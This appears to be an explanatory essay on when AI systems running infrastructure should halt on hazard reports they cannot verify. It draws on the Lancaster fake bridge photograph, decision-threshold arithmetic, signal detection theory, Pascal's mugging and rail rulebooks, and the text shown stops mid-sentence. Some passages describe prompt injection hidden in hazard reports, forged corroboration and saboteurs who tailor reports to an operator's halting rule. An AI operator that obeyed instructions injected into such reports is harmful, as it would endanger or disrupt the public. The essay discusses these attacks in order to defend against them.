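# When AI systems running infrastructure should halt on hazard reports they cannot verify

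## What is an AI operator deciding when it gets a hazard report it cannot check?

Railways, pipelines and power networks sometimes have to stop when continuing would be dangerous. The people who run them receive warnings from instruments, staff and the public, and some of those warnings are false. Companies are now giving AI systems part of this work, and an AI system that can stop a service will eventually receive a warning it cannot confirm. Stopping for a false warning does harm, but continuing despite a true one can do much more.

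An *AI operator* is an AI system authorized to change how a piece of infrastructure runs or to stop it. A *hazard report* is a message, sent by a person, sensor or machine, that continued operation is dangerous. To *halt* is to stop the service, or the affected part of it, until someone rules out or removes the hazard.

A case from north-west England has every part of the problem except an AI operator. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District. Nobody reported damage, but a photograph spread on social media that appeared to show Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately suspended all services over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found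 the bridge intact. The stop lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*.

People made that decision. Lord Hendy of Richmond Hill, a transport minister, explained it in a written answer on 22 December, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). He wrote that Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. In such cases its response teams caution trains (the driver goes slowly, ready to stop), suspend movements and send staff to look. At the same time, they compare the report with information from drivers, CCTV and structural monitoring systems.

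An AI operator with that authority, sent the same picture at the same hour, could have searched the camera feeds and structural sensors of every bridge in the county within seconds, which no control room can do. It would still have needed a person to inspect the masonry. If copies of one system ran the whole network, they would tend to respond to a given picture in the same way, so anyone who learned what stops trains at Lancaster would have a fair idea of what stops them elsewhere. Written protocols already make human controllers' responses somewhat uniform, though controllers also use their own judgement.

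### Four outcomes and who pays for them

The operator chooses between halting and carrying on without knowing whether the hazard is real, so its decision can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Justified halt | The hazard is real and the operator stops | Passengers or customers lose the service for a time; the owner pays for inspection and repair |
| Needless halt | There is no hazard and the operator stops | The same people lose the service and get no protection in return; the owner or the taxpayer pays |
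| Miss | The hazard is real and the operator carries on | People on the train or near the pipe or power line, in injury or death; afterwards the owner, in damage and liability |
| Correct continuation | There is no hazard and the operator carries on | Nobody |

The halt at Lancaster was needless. According to 1News, a Network Rail spokesperson said it had delayed passengers at the taxpayer's expense and added to the workload of front-line teams. In *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), the law firm CMS raises the unsettled legal question of who pays for inspections and passenger refunds when misinformation triggers a precautionary shutdown.

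A needless halt usually spreads a modest loss over many people, and it is discovered as soon as somebody inspects the site. Failing to halt for a real hazard can put the whole loss on a few people, who may have had no say and no warning. The *decision threshold*, the probability of a hazard above which halting is the better choice, depends on how the harms from these two errors compare. Needless halts also do harm later, because people who respond to many alarms that needed no action may respond more slowly or weakly to the next, an effect known as *alarm fatigue*.

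The harm caused by stopping also differs between kinds of infrastructure. A *safe state* is a condition in which the hazard can do little harm, and a stopped train is usually in one, though not if it is on fire in a tunnel. A power network has no comparable state. Cutting power to a line removes the danger that it will start a fire, but also takes electricity from everyone it serves, some of whom may depend on it for heating or medical equipment. An AI operator that shut off power as readily as a railway stops trains would be moving harm from one group to another.

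The operator can also choose a *graded response*, a measure between carrying on and halting, such as cautioning trains. Even if it does halt trains, suspending traffic over one bridge is far less disruptive than closing a region's railway. The value of a graded response depends on the hazard. Running slowly helps if the driver can see an obstruction and stop short of it, but helps much less if the viaduct looks sound and will give way under the weight of a train.

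### What "cannot verify" can mean

Sometimes the operator has no way to check a report. Suppose a former contractor writes that a weld in a buried pipeline is defective, and no instrument on that stretch can detect the defect. Waiting an hour won't help, because no better evidence will arrive. If the operator halts the pipeline, it will have no clear point at which to restart unless the owner is prepared to dig.

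At Lancaster, Network Rail could inspect the bridge, but a train might have reached it before an engineer did. The halt held the trains back until somebody had looked, and the length of the inspection limited the disruption. This is a large part of why the decision looks reasonable even though the picture was fake.

The hardest case to recognise is one where a check seems to succeed because the person who forged the report also forged the confirmation. For example, a second account posts the same damage from another angle, or the caller supplies a number for a "site engineer", who answers and agrees. An intruder might send a false alarm through a control network and also alter the sensor readings that would contradict it. Confirmations that trace back to the reporter add nothing, however many there are, so the operator needs *corroboration*, meaning evidence for or against the report from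 a source that the reporter does not control.

The earthquake shows how easily this goes wrong. It was real, anyone could confirm it, and it made a damaged bridge more plausible than on an ordinary night. But it was no evidence that this bridge was damaged, and it required no effort from the maker of the picture. A forger can wait for a night when the background facts fit the false report.

Government security agencies have begun to treat manipulated inputs as a hazard of AI in industrial control. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns that attackers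 can manipulate an AI system's data to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. It also lists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to a model inside material that it reads. A hazard report written in ordinary language could easily carry such instructions. The agencies want staff to learn to check an AI system's output against other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against their own senses.

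Software can help distinguish real physical faults from disturbances caused by a cyberattack. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes models that do this using live grid measurements and substation data traffic. How useful they are against a forged report depends on which of those data streams the attacker can alter, because an attacker who can write to all of them can make the data match the report.

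### Where false reports come from

A *false alarm*, a report of a hazard that does not exist, is often an honest error. A driver may mistake a shadow for a crack, or a sensor may drift out of calibration. AI monitoring tools also make errors, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list the resulting unnecessary downtime as a risk. The rate of honest errors depends little on how the operator responds to them, so an operator can estimate it from its records. The agencies advise owners to compare a system's false positives with the *base rate* of true ones. The base rate is how often the hazard occurs, before anyone takes a report into account. Where real hazards are very rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms.

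A prankster wants amusement or attention and may not care whether anything stops. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) attributes the Lancaster picture to a "prankster" who took advantage of the earthquake. That is a guess about motive, and whoever posted the picture may not have expected any trains to stop. Two weeks after the event, CMS noted that the image's origin was still unverified, that it was only suspected to be AI-generated, and that no formal investigation had opened.

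Extortion and sabotage are more purposeful. An extortionist threatens a stoppage to get paid, and so has a reason to make the first false report convincing and to be able to repeat it. A saboteur may want the stoppage itself, which can be very simple to cause. In Poland in 2023, people stopped trains by broadcasting a radio signal. A saboteur may also want the operator to stop believing reports. In an *exhaustion attack*, someone sends false reports in bulk to use up an operator's capacity to respond or its willingness to believe them.

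The sender's motive matters because extortionists and saboteurs can study the operator's rule and write their reports to suit it. A rule that works well against honest mistakes may help a saboteur. The operator can seldom tell from a single report which kind of sender wrote it.

False warnings have always been easy to make, since anyone with a telephone could claim that a bridge had fallen. Generative AI, software that produces images, speech and text on request, has made it easier to fake evidence for them. A believable photograph of a particular viaduct with a hole in it used to take editing skill and some hours of work. The Lancaster picture had reached Network Rail by half past midnight on the night of the earthquake.

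A photograph used to be stronger evidence than a phone call because few people could fake one well. The strength of a report as evidence is measured by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the hazard is real than if it is not. As forgery gets easier, pictures of broken bridges turn up more often when no bridge has broken, so the ratio falls, even for a passer-by's genuine photograph of real damage.

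Lancaster is weaker evidence of this change than it first appears. Somebody with ordinary editing software could have made the picture, and if Network Rail did treat it like a phone call, a phone call might have stopped the same trains. Some operators follow a *precautionary stop rule*, a standing instruction to halt on any report of a given kind without weighing its probability. Under such a rule, making a forgery more realistic has very little effect on the decision to halt. The picture's realism may have mattered earlier, by making people share the picture until the railway noticed it.

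### How much authority AI has in late 2026

Most of the AI now used in infrastructure advises people who still control the equipment. The clearest examples are in electricity. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees most of the state's grid, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission equipment out of service. Each night, AI agents analyse over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, and another agent watches critical outages and alerts staff to emerging problems. Human reviewers make the final decisions, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system and has a commercial interest in it, but this division of authority is common. The Electric Power Research Institute offers a tool called aLLarMa that sorts alarms by urgency and answers control-room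 staff's questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026). The US Department of Energy is funding more tools to support grid operators in real time, as *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July.

An AI tool that only gives advice can still end up controlling how people respond to hazards. If it ranks alarms, it determines which hazard reports a busy controller reads first, and a report at the bottom may get no attention until too late. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. At the industry panel that Khuhro describes, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model overlooks, and part of the answer was that humans remain as a second line of defence. Humans are a weaker defence if they have come to depend on the model's ranking.

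AI systems also control infrastructure directly, mostly in narrow tasks. Stewart and colleagues found in September 2025 that utilities were still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, but that some closed-loop systems, which act on their own conclusions, were already working. One at Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, and it reroutes power and isolates faults automatically. Stewart and colleagues credit it with preventing 536 outages. The wildfire monitoring they describe in regions such as California is even closer to an AI operator's dilemma. If an AI model there sends a hazard report of high fire risk near a power line, the system can trigger a halt by shutting down the line, or a graded measure by changing its protection settings.

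Official advice is to keep such authority limited. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models close to the equipment, where some industrial controllers already use them to spot anomalies or hold a known safe state. They place large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mainly in business systems, and say these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They consider language models too unreliable for safety decisions because the models can invent plausible falsehoods. Better models may weaken that objection, but they help less with forged reports, because an operator that reasons correctly from false information can still stop the train.

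AI systems are gaining authority over infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. They point out that if a utility's AI-enabled control system fails, homes may lose power or water.

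Even regulators have trouble establishing how far this has already gone. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to submit within 60 days an inventory of every way they use AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* mentions predicting outages and demand, examining drone images for overgrown trees, inspecting equipment and serving customers, uses that are mostly remote from any decision to halt.

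## How likely must the hazard be before stopping is worth the cost?

Suppose that an AI operator controls the trains over a bridge and receives a report of damage that it cannot check. Let p be the probability that the damage is real. If there is no damage, a halt wastes an amount K, which includes delays, refunds, the inspection and any harm that the stop does to people. If there is damage, a timely halt avoids a loss of L. On average, halting saves p × L and wastes (1 − p) × K, so it is the better choice when

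p × L > (1 − p) × K

or, after rearranging,

p / (1 − p) > K / L

Halting is worthwhile when the odds that the hazard is real exceed K/L, where K is the loss from a needless halt and L is the loss a timely halt would avoid. As a probability, this threshold is K/(K + L). If K is a tenth of L, the threshold odds are 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 in work on detecting electronic signals.

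L is easy to overestimate. If a pier has already cracked, the owner must repair it whether or not the trains stop, so the cost of the repair does not belong in L. L should include harm to the train, its passengers and anyone below only to the extent that the halt would come in time to prevent it, minus the losses the halt causes. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, make the same point about medical tests. If a disease has no effective treatment, a doctor who misses it may do little extra harm, however severe the disease is.

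### A worked example

The odds of a real hazard depend on the base rate and on the report. Bayes' rule combines them: the odds after the report equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the report's likelihood ratio. The operator should therefore halt when

likelihood ratio > (K / L) ÷ prior odds

All the figures in this example are invented. A needless halt costs £100,000 and a timely one avoids a loss of £50 million, so halting is worth the cost once the odds of the hazard reach 1 to 500. There has been an earthquake, and the prior odds that it damaged the bridge are 1 to 10,000. A report therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least 20 to justify a halt.

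An image that shows the bridge damaged appears online. If the bridge is damaged, the probability that such an image appears that night is 0.5. The table compares a world where fakes are rare with one where they are common.

| | Fakes rare | Fakes common |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the image if the bridge is damaged | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the image if it is intact | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5,000 | 10 |
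| Odds of damage after the image | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Average loss that halting avoids | £16.7 million | £50,000 |
| Average cost wasted by halting | £67,000 | £100,000 |
| Better choice | Halt | Carry on |

The image is the same in both worlds, and so is the bridge. Only the rate of fakes differs. The image stops justifying a halt once it appears on more than one intact night in 40, a probability of 0.025. (The example holds the rate of fakes fixed, though a forger who knows the operator's rule may change it.)

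In the second world, letting trains run means accepting a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the next one runs onto a damaged bridge. Anyone who finds that risk unacceptable is in effect setting L above £100 million, the value at which this image would justify a halt.

A partial response can be worthwhile at lower odds of damage than a full halt. Suppose that running trains at walking pace costs £5,000 and would avoid half the loss, because the driver might see the damage in time. In the second world, this would avoid an average loss of about £25,000, so it is worth doing even though a halt is not. The slower option also makes a full halt harder to justify. Stopping the trains completely costs another £95,000 and avoids only the remaining £25 million of loss, so the operator should do it only when the odds of damage are higher than about 1 to 263, compared with 1 to 500 if slowing were not an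 option.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If a structural sensor would register nine collapses in ten, a blank reading has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. In the first world, this reduces the combined ratio from 5,000 to 500, which still justifies a halt. In the second, it reduces the ratio from 10 to 1, which returns the operator to the odds it had before anyone posted the image. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the true state of the bridge. As Swets and colleagues warn, counting the same information twice doubles its effect and distorts the estimate. The prior odds already include the earthquake, so the operator must not count it again as support for the image.

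### When the evidence comes in degrees

An image is either received or not, but a strain gauge gives a range of readings, and an AI model may score a report's credibility. The operator has to decide how high a reading or score should stop the trains. *Signal detection theory* is the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions.

Suppose the operator scores each night's evidence on a single scale. Nights with damage tend to score higher than nights without, but the two distributions overlap. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

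Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard version of the theory, in which the scores with a hazard and the scores without one form two bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the curves' means divided by their shared standard deviation. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless, while at 4 they barely overlap. The operator halts when the score exceeds the *criterion*. The criterion fixes both the hit rate, the share of real hazards that lead to a halt, and the false-alarm rate, the share of hazard-free occasions that do.

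Lowering the threshold for acting raises the rates of both correct detections and false alarms. In an example from breast-cancer screening, Swets and colleagues suppose that doctors follow up any woman whose probability of cancer is above 5%. The doctors find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the threshold at 2%, they find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women.

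A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, for every possible criterion, is known as an ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). Worthless evidence gives a straight diagonal line, and a higher d′ gives a curve that bulges further towards the corner where the operator catches every hazard and raises no false alarms. Better evidence moves the operator to a higher curve, whereas a change of criterion only moves it along the curve it is on. The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that criterion. The best point is therefore where the slope equals the ratio that a report needs to justify a halt, which Landy writes as β:

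β = (probability of no hazard ÷ probability of a hazard) × K/L

For the invented bridge, β is 10,000 × 1/500, or 20. With bell curves, the best criterion is

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and c is in standard deviations above the average score on a night without damage. Putting 20 into this formula gives the following results.

| d′ | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Needless halts per justified halt |
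|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 0.6% | 0.02% | about 380 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 31% | 0.6% | about 200 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 69% | 0.6% | about 90 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 89% | 0.3% | about 33 |

An operator with a d′ of 1 would miss more than 99% of damaged bridges even if it followed the best possible rule, because its evidence is so weak that stopping more often would waste more than it saved. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 more than doubles the hit rate with almost no increase in false alarms, which changing the criterion could not do.

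Forged reports fit the bell curves badly. Forgers want to be believed, so their reports are likely to score near the top of the scale. A very convincing report could then be weaker evidence of damage than a moderately convincing one. An operator facing forgeries should compare likelihood ratios directly rather than assume that a higher score always means a more probable hazard.

An owner can also use the theory to test an AI operator. Landy works through a case in which an observer answers "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 without one, which gives a d′ of about 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385. An owner could do the same with simulated hazard reports, some true and some false, since real bridge failures are far too rare to supply the data. The result would show whether an operator that halts too often is poor at telling true reports from false ones or has its criterion in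 the wrong place. Poor discrimination calls for better evidence or a better model, but a misplaced criterion may be fixed by changing one number.

### Why most warnings of rare hazards are false

The figures in the last column of the table follow from the rarity of the hazard and need not mean the system is bad. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) analysed devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Even with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, only a small proportion of the warnings would come before a real collision, because a car is almost never about to crash. A small error rate over all the safe moments produces more alarms than a high detection rate over the few dangerous ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found the same pattern even in very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

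Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, gives the arithmetic for an imaginary cargo scanner. Out of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner flags 90 of those 100 and 500 (5%) of the 10,000 harmless items, so only 90 of its 590 alarms, or 15%, are true. If there is time to put the flagged items through a second, better scanner, the figure rises to 81%. The share of true alarms is far lower when threats are rarer. Swets and colleagues report an estimate for a plastic explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered. It would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of other luggage, and in normal use it would have produced 5 million false alarms for each true one. Those figures imply about one bomb in 95 million bags.

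According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit alarms commonly specified a high detection rate and did not mention false alarms. A manufacturer can meet such a specification with an alarm that sounds almost constantly.

An operator can be right to halt for an alarm that is usually false. Suppose the invented bridge has a monitor that detects 99% of serious damage and raises a false alarm on 1% of other nights. After an alarm, the odds of damage are about 1 to 101, so roughly 99% of the halts it causes will be needless. But those odds are still well above the threshold of 1 to 500. The railway would spend about £10 million on needless halts for each £50 million loss it avoided. A good rule can therefore cause mostly needless halts, though staff who see only the false alarms may not believe the rule is good.

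The calculation also needs a base rate drawn from the right group of cases. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever should be grouped with other people who have those symptoms, among whom the disease is much more common than in the general population. For the same reason, a bridge just after an earthquake needs a different base rate from the same bridge on an ordinary night.

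### What happens when the inputs are wrong

Nobody will know K, L or the base rate precisely, and an error in any of them changes the required likelihood ratio in proportion. If K is really £1 million because a halt at rush hour disrupts half the region, the required ratio is 200 instead of 20. With the original K, if the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10,000, the required ratio is 2.

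Errors in K and L matter more when a report is close to the threshold. When fakes were rare, the image had a ratio of 5,000, so K could be 250 times too low, or L 250 times too high, before carrying on became the better choice. When fakes were common, its ratio was 10, and halving K to £50,000 would be enough to make halting break even. An estimate of the cost of delay could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so for reports near the threshold the formula can show that the decision is close but can't settle it.

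Kaivanto and Steel show how much the base rate alone can matter. They take a cost ratio of 1 to 400 from a 1971 analysis of tuberculosis diagnosis and apply it to three populations, using the same test, with a d′ of 1, for each. At a prevalence of 0.05%, their figure for the United States, the best criterion wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people and finds 14% of cases. At Romania's prevalence of 0.12%, the best criterion's rates are 10% and 40%. In the Lusaka province of Zambia, where prevalence was 0.87%, they are 78% and 96%. Kaivanto and Steel add that Romania's average overstates the rate for most Romanians, because the disease is concentrated in particular groups. Similarly, an AI operator that used one average failure rate for every bridge on a network would halt too readily at the many sound bridges and not readily enough at the few weak ones.

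Landy reports that when signals become rarer or errors have worse consequences, observers in laboratory studies usually move their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the theory recommends. Experts without an agreed calculation can also disagree widely. Swets and colleagues cite a survey that asked medical directors of AIDS testing centres how likely infection had to be before they would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient. A quarter would do so once the probability passed 15%, while half wanted at least 95%.

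K can also include injuries. Passengers on a crowded train stranded in hot weather may fall ill, and some may force the doors and walk along the track. If one halt in 50 led to an accident costing £5 million, that would add an average of £100,000 to each halt. In the bridge example, K would double, and a report would need a likelihood ratio of 40. A halt can also cause problems elsewhere. According to Swets and colleagues, a single aircraft that circles a busy airport after a wind-shear warning can put air traffic controllers under extra strain for several hours. A justified halt carries the same risks, so they reduce L as well as raising K. Where stopping is more dangerous than continuing, as for a burning train in a tunnel, L is negative and a halt is not justified however likely the hazard is.

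Both amounts have to be in the same unit, which usually means putting a money value on injury and death. Many people object to that, and some hold that no number of delayed passengers can outweigh one death. But Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies some balance of costs and benefits, so refusing to name a figure doesn't avoid the comparison. The implied balance can be calculated from the threshold. Suppose an anonymous phone call about the invented bridge has a likelihood ratio of 2, so that the odds of damage after the call are 1 to 5,000. A precautionary rule that halts trains on every such call makes sense only if L is at least 5,000 times K, which here means £500 million, or if damage is more common than the example assumes. Kaivanto and Steel apply the same method to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. They caution that it reveals values that would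 justify a threshold, which may not be the values that the people who set it had in mind.

### When the claimed loss is enormous

As L grows, K/L falls towards zero. Sometimes an owner should want this, because the operator of a dam above a city ought to act on a slim chance of failure. It becomes a problem when the report is the only evidence for the size of L. Suppose a caller says that the next train will set off a device that kills much of a city, a loss of £500 billion. With K still at £100,000, the threshold odds are 1 to 5 million. If the operator puts the odds that the caller is truthful at 1 to a million, it should halt. If it puts them below the threshold, the caller can lower the threshold by claiming a larger loss.

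Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, introduced it in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to kill more people than ordinary notation can express. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but the stranger can name larger numbers faster than the victim's confidence in the threat can reasonably shrink, so the average loss from refusing exceeds five dollars. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with Pascal as the victim, who gives his wallet to an unarmed mugger in return for a promise of an immense number of extra days of happy life.

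Almost everyone agrees that the victim should not pay, but they disagree about why. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that claims of larger stakes deserve lower probabilities. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a huge number of others, so the chance of being one of them should shrink as the number grows. The threshold formula multiplies the odds by L, so a caller gains nothing by exaggerating if the odds fall at least as fast as L rises. Yudkowsky later objected that a strict penalty could prevent someone from believing in a vast threat even with overwhelming evidence. The penalty would also be a mistake for the dam, because many lives plainly do depend on its operator. It fits best where the claimed stakes go far beyond anything the operator already knows about the site.

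Others argue that utilities are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A limit stops the mugger from raising the stakes forever. But close to the limit, further deaths hardly matter, and a high limit still leaves room for a very large threat. An infrastructure operator can often use a physical limit instead of a moral one. A train carries a known number of people, and only so many can be under the bridge. If the operator takes L from its own records rather than from the report, the caller's mention of a city does not change the threshold of 1 to 500. The records will sometimes be incomplete, for example if a wagon carries an undeclared chemical, so the operator should be able to revise L when independent evidence supports a larger figure.

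A third reply is that the opposite claim is just as easy to make. Another caller could say that stopping the train will set off the device. If the two stories are equally credible, they cancel out, but the balance has to be almost exact. When the stakes are vast, even a slight difference in credibility leaves a large expected loss on one side. On a railway, there is usually reason to favour the warning that calls for stopping, since stationary trains are safer than moving ones. The choice is more evenly balanced on a power network, where cutting a line can kill people as well as protect them. Two opposite warnings could both be right there, so the operator needs to estimate the harm on each side before it can set a threshold.

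## What do rail rulebooks require when a report is in doubt?

A signaller who hears that a bridge may be damaged follows a rulebook rather than working out the odds. The rulebook sets out in advance how to respond to most kinds of report. Its rules therefore show where railways have in effect set the decision threshold, and how much that threshold depends on who is calling.

Britain's main-line railways share a Rule Book, GERT8000. Its most relevant module here is the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB)'s *General signalling regulations* (2024), which is written for signallers. The edition now in force, RSSB's *General signalling regulations* (2025), made only one change that bears on doubtful reports, widening the group of people who can authorise normal speed after a rail defect.

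### A stranger reports that a lorry has hit a bridge

Suppose a passer-by sees a lorry hit a bridge that carries trains over a road, and rings the police. Under Network Rail's *Police bridge strike protocol* (2019), the police control room must immediately tell Network Rail about any reported strike, whatever the damage. It passes on the time and location as soon as it has them. Network Rail staff log the report and contact the signaller, who must then:

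1. stop trains from crossing the bridge, unless special instructions for that signal box allow them to run;
2. tell Operations Control, the office that manages incidents;
3. arrange for a bridge strike examiner, or a nominee with similar duties, to inspect the bridge;
4. follow the examiner's instructions, which may allow trains to cross at normal speed or more slowly.

If the examiner sets a lower speed, the signaller stops each train and tells the driver what happened, where the bridge is and how fast to go. Trains are typically moving again within an hour of the first call.

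Britain has a precautionary stop rule for bridge strikes. No step requires the signaller to decide whether the passer-by is telling the truth. The duty to stop trains begins when the signaller becomes "aware" of a strike. "Aware" could require stronger evidence than an anonymous claim, but the police protocol covers any reported strike, and Network Rail describes trains being stopped before anyone inspects the bridge.

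Only someone with the right competence can clear the bridge and end the halt. The rules on fishplates, the metal bars that join two lengths of rail, also set a higher standard for reports that would relax the response. If a signaller hears that both fishplates on a rail have broken, trains must stop, whoever reports it. If only one of the pair has broken, trains may run over it at up to 20 mph, but only if the report comes from a rail defect specialist or someone who has carried out a basic visual inspection.

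An AI operator that followed these rules would be easier to trick into halting needlessly than into missing a real hazard. A forger could stop the trains just by reporting a strike, but would have to pass as an examiner to restart them. This imbalance makes sense where a miss is hundreds of times worse than a needless halt, but it doesn't protect a railway from an attacker who wants to stop its trains.

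Sometimes a bridge strike is reported only after trains have crossed the bridge. Their safe passage is some evidence that the bridge is sound, but a weakened structure can still fail under a heavier load. The signaller tries to find out when the strike happened, what type of vehicle was involved and whether anyone has reported damage. The rule still requires trains to stop, but Operations Control can then say which types of train may cross and at what speed.

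### When trains may keep moving slowly

If the lorry hits a bridge that carries a road over the railway, the signaller can send one train to look before the examiner arrives. Its driver stops short of the bridge and, unless there is obvious damage or debris on the line, passes under it at no more than 5 mph. If the driver reports that the line appears safe, later trains may pass at up to 20 mph until an examiner has seen the bridge.

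RSSB sets out a range of such graded responses.

| Report | First response | What must happen before normal running |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or distorted rail | Stop trains on that line | A competent person examines the rail; trains may run slowly in the meantime if a specialist permits it |
| Vehicle has hit a bridge carrying the railway | Stop trains, unless special instructions let them run | An examiner clears the bridge |
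| Vehicle has hit a bridge over the railway | Send one train to look at up to 5 mph | An examiner clears the bridge |
| Fire, insecure load or other fault on a train | Stop that train and any that would pass it | Staff deal with the train; if they find nothing wrong, a driver checks the line at caution |
| People on or near the line | Stop each train, warn the driver and let it proceed at caution | The signaller is sure the line is clear |
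| Large animal inside the railway fence | The same | The signaller is sure the line is clear |
| People beside the line who are not moving towards it | Signal trains normally | Nothing further |

Whether signallers may use a train to examine the line depends mostly on whether its driver could see the hazard in time. The regulations therefore forbid it after reports of damaged rails, subsidence or bridge damage not caused by a road vehicle, and an engineer has to go instead. The Lancaster picture was a report of such bridge damage.

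When a train is allowed to examine the line, no other train can follow it until its driver has reported back. If the original report was of a track defect and the driver finds nothing, later trains are still limited to 20 mph until an engineer confirms that the track is sound. Seeing no defect from the cab is evidence that there isn't one, but a driver would miss many small cracks.

In most of these cases, a train has to stop before it can proceed slowly, because the signaller must speak to the driver. The rules allow one shortcut, which is for the signaller to radio the warning to moving trains where an instruction permits it. This reduces delay but makes the precaution depend on the radio.

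Machines also send hazard reports, and railways design many of these machines to err towards stopping trains. A track circuit runs a current through the rails, and a train's wheels divert the current, so the signalling shows that stretch as occupied. A power failure has the same effect. This is *fail-safe design*, in which likely equipment faults put the system into its safe state. It causes more false alarms, and anyone who can interfere with the circuit can stop trains without reporting anything.

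If a track circuit shows "occupied" for no known reason, the signaller must arrange for someone to examine the line, unless already sure that nothing obstructs it. If the circuit flickers between occupied and clear, the signaller may have to treat it as failed. If it settles before a technician arrives, normal working can resume only after at least three trains have passed and the circuit has worked properly for each train and between trains. An AI operator could use a similar rule for any sensor that has given contradictory readings, though three good readings prove much less if an intruder controls the sensor.

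Losing a safety aid doesn't always stop traffic. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System can automatically brake a train that passes a red signal, and a unit alerts the signaller to faults in that system. If the unit fails a test, the signaller must call a technician immediately but may continue to work normally.

### Bridges graded before anyone hits them

Some bridges can survive a lorry strike with little risk to the trains above. Engineers can assess a bridge's robustness in advance, and the railway may then issue instructions that let trains run after a strike before anyone examines the bridge, according to a summary of Network Rail's standards at GlobalSpec. This is why the duty to stop trains has an exception for special instructions. When following these instructions, the signaller relies on an assessment that engineers made without time pressure.

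The threshold of 1 to 500 from the invented bridge example shows why grading helps. Suppose a strike leaves a weak bridge dangerous one time in 50, and a robust bridge one time in 100,000. Trains should stop at the weak bridge unless more than about nine in ten callers are mistaken or dishonest. At the robust bridge, they should keep running even if every caller is truthful.

So the operator hardly needs to judge the caller's credibility at either bridge. Credibility matters for bridges in between, or when false calls outnumber true ones many times over. A report that the robust bridge has visibly shifted is different from a report of an ordinary strike, so the grading for ordinary strikes no longer applies.

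Grading suits AI operators well because it settles the hardest judgement in advance, rather than at a moment when somebody may be trying to manipulate it. But an owner would have to do the engineering for each structure and each kind of hazard, because a bridge that can withstand lorries may still be weak in an earthquake or flood. The owner would also have to keep the results up to date.

### The American "credible report"

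The General Code of Operating Rules, which many railroads in the western and central United States follow, requires employees to take the safe course when in doubt. This is enough guidance when one course is obviously safer, but not when both are dangerous. The Code is more exact about *restricted speed*, at which the crew must be able to stop within half the distance they can see and may go no faster than 20 mph.

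Federal law is more particular about who is reporting. Part 234 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers the lights and gates at level crossings, which Americans call grade crossings. It defines a *credible report* of a malfunction by two conditions:

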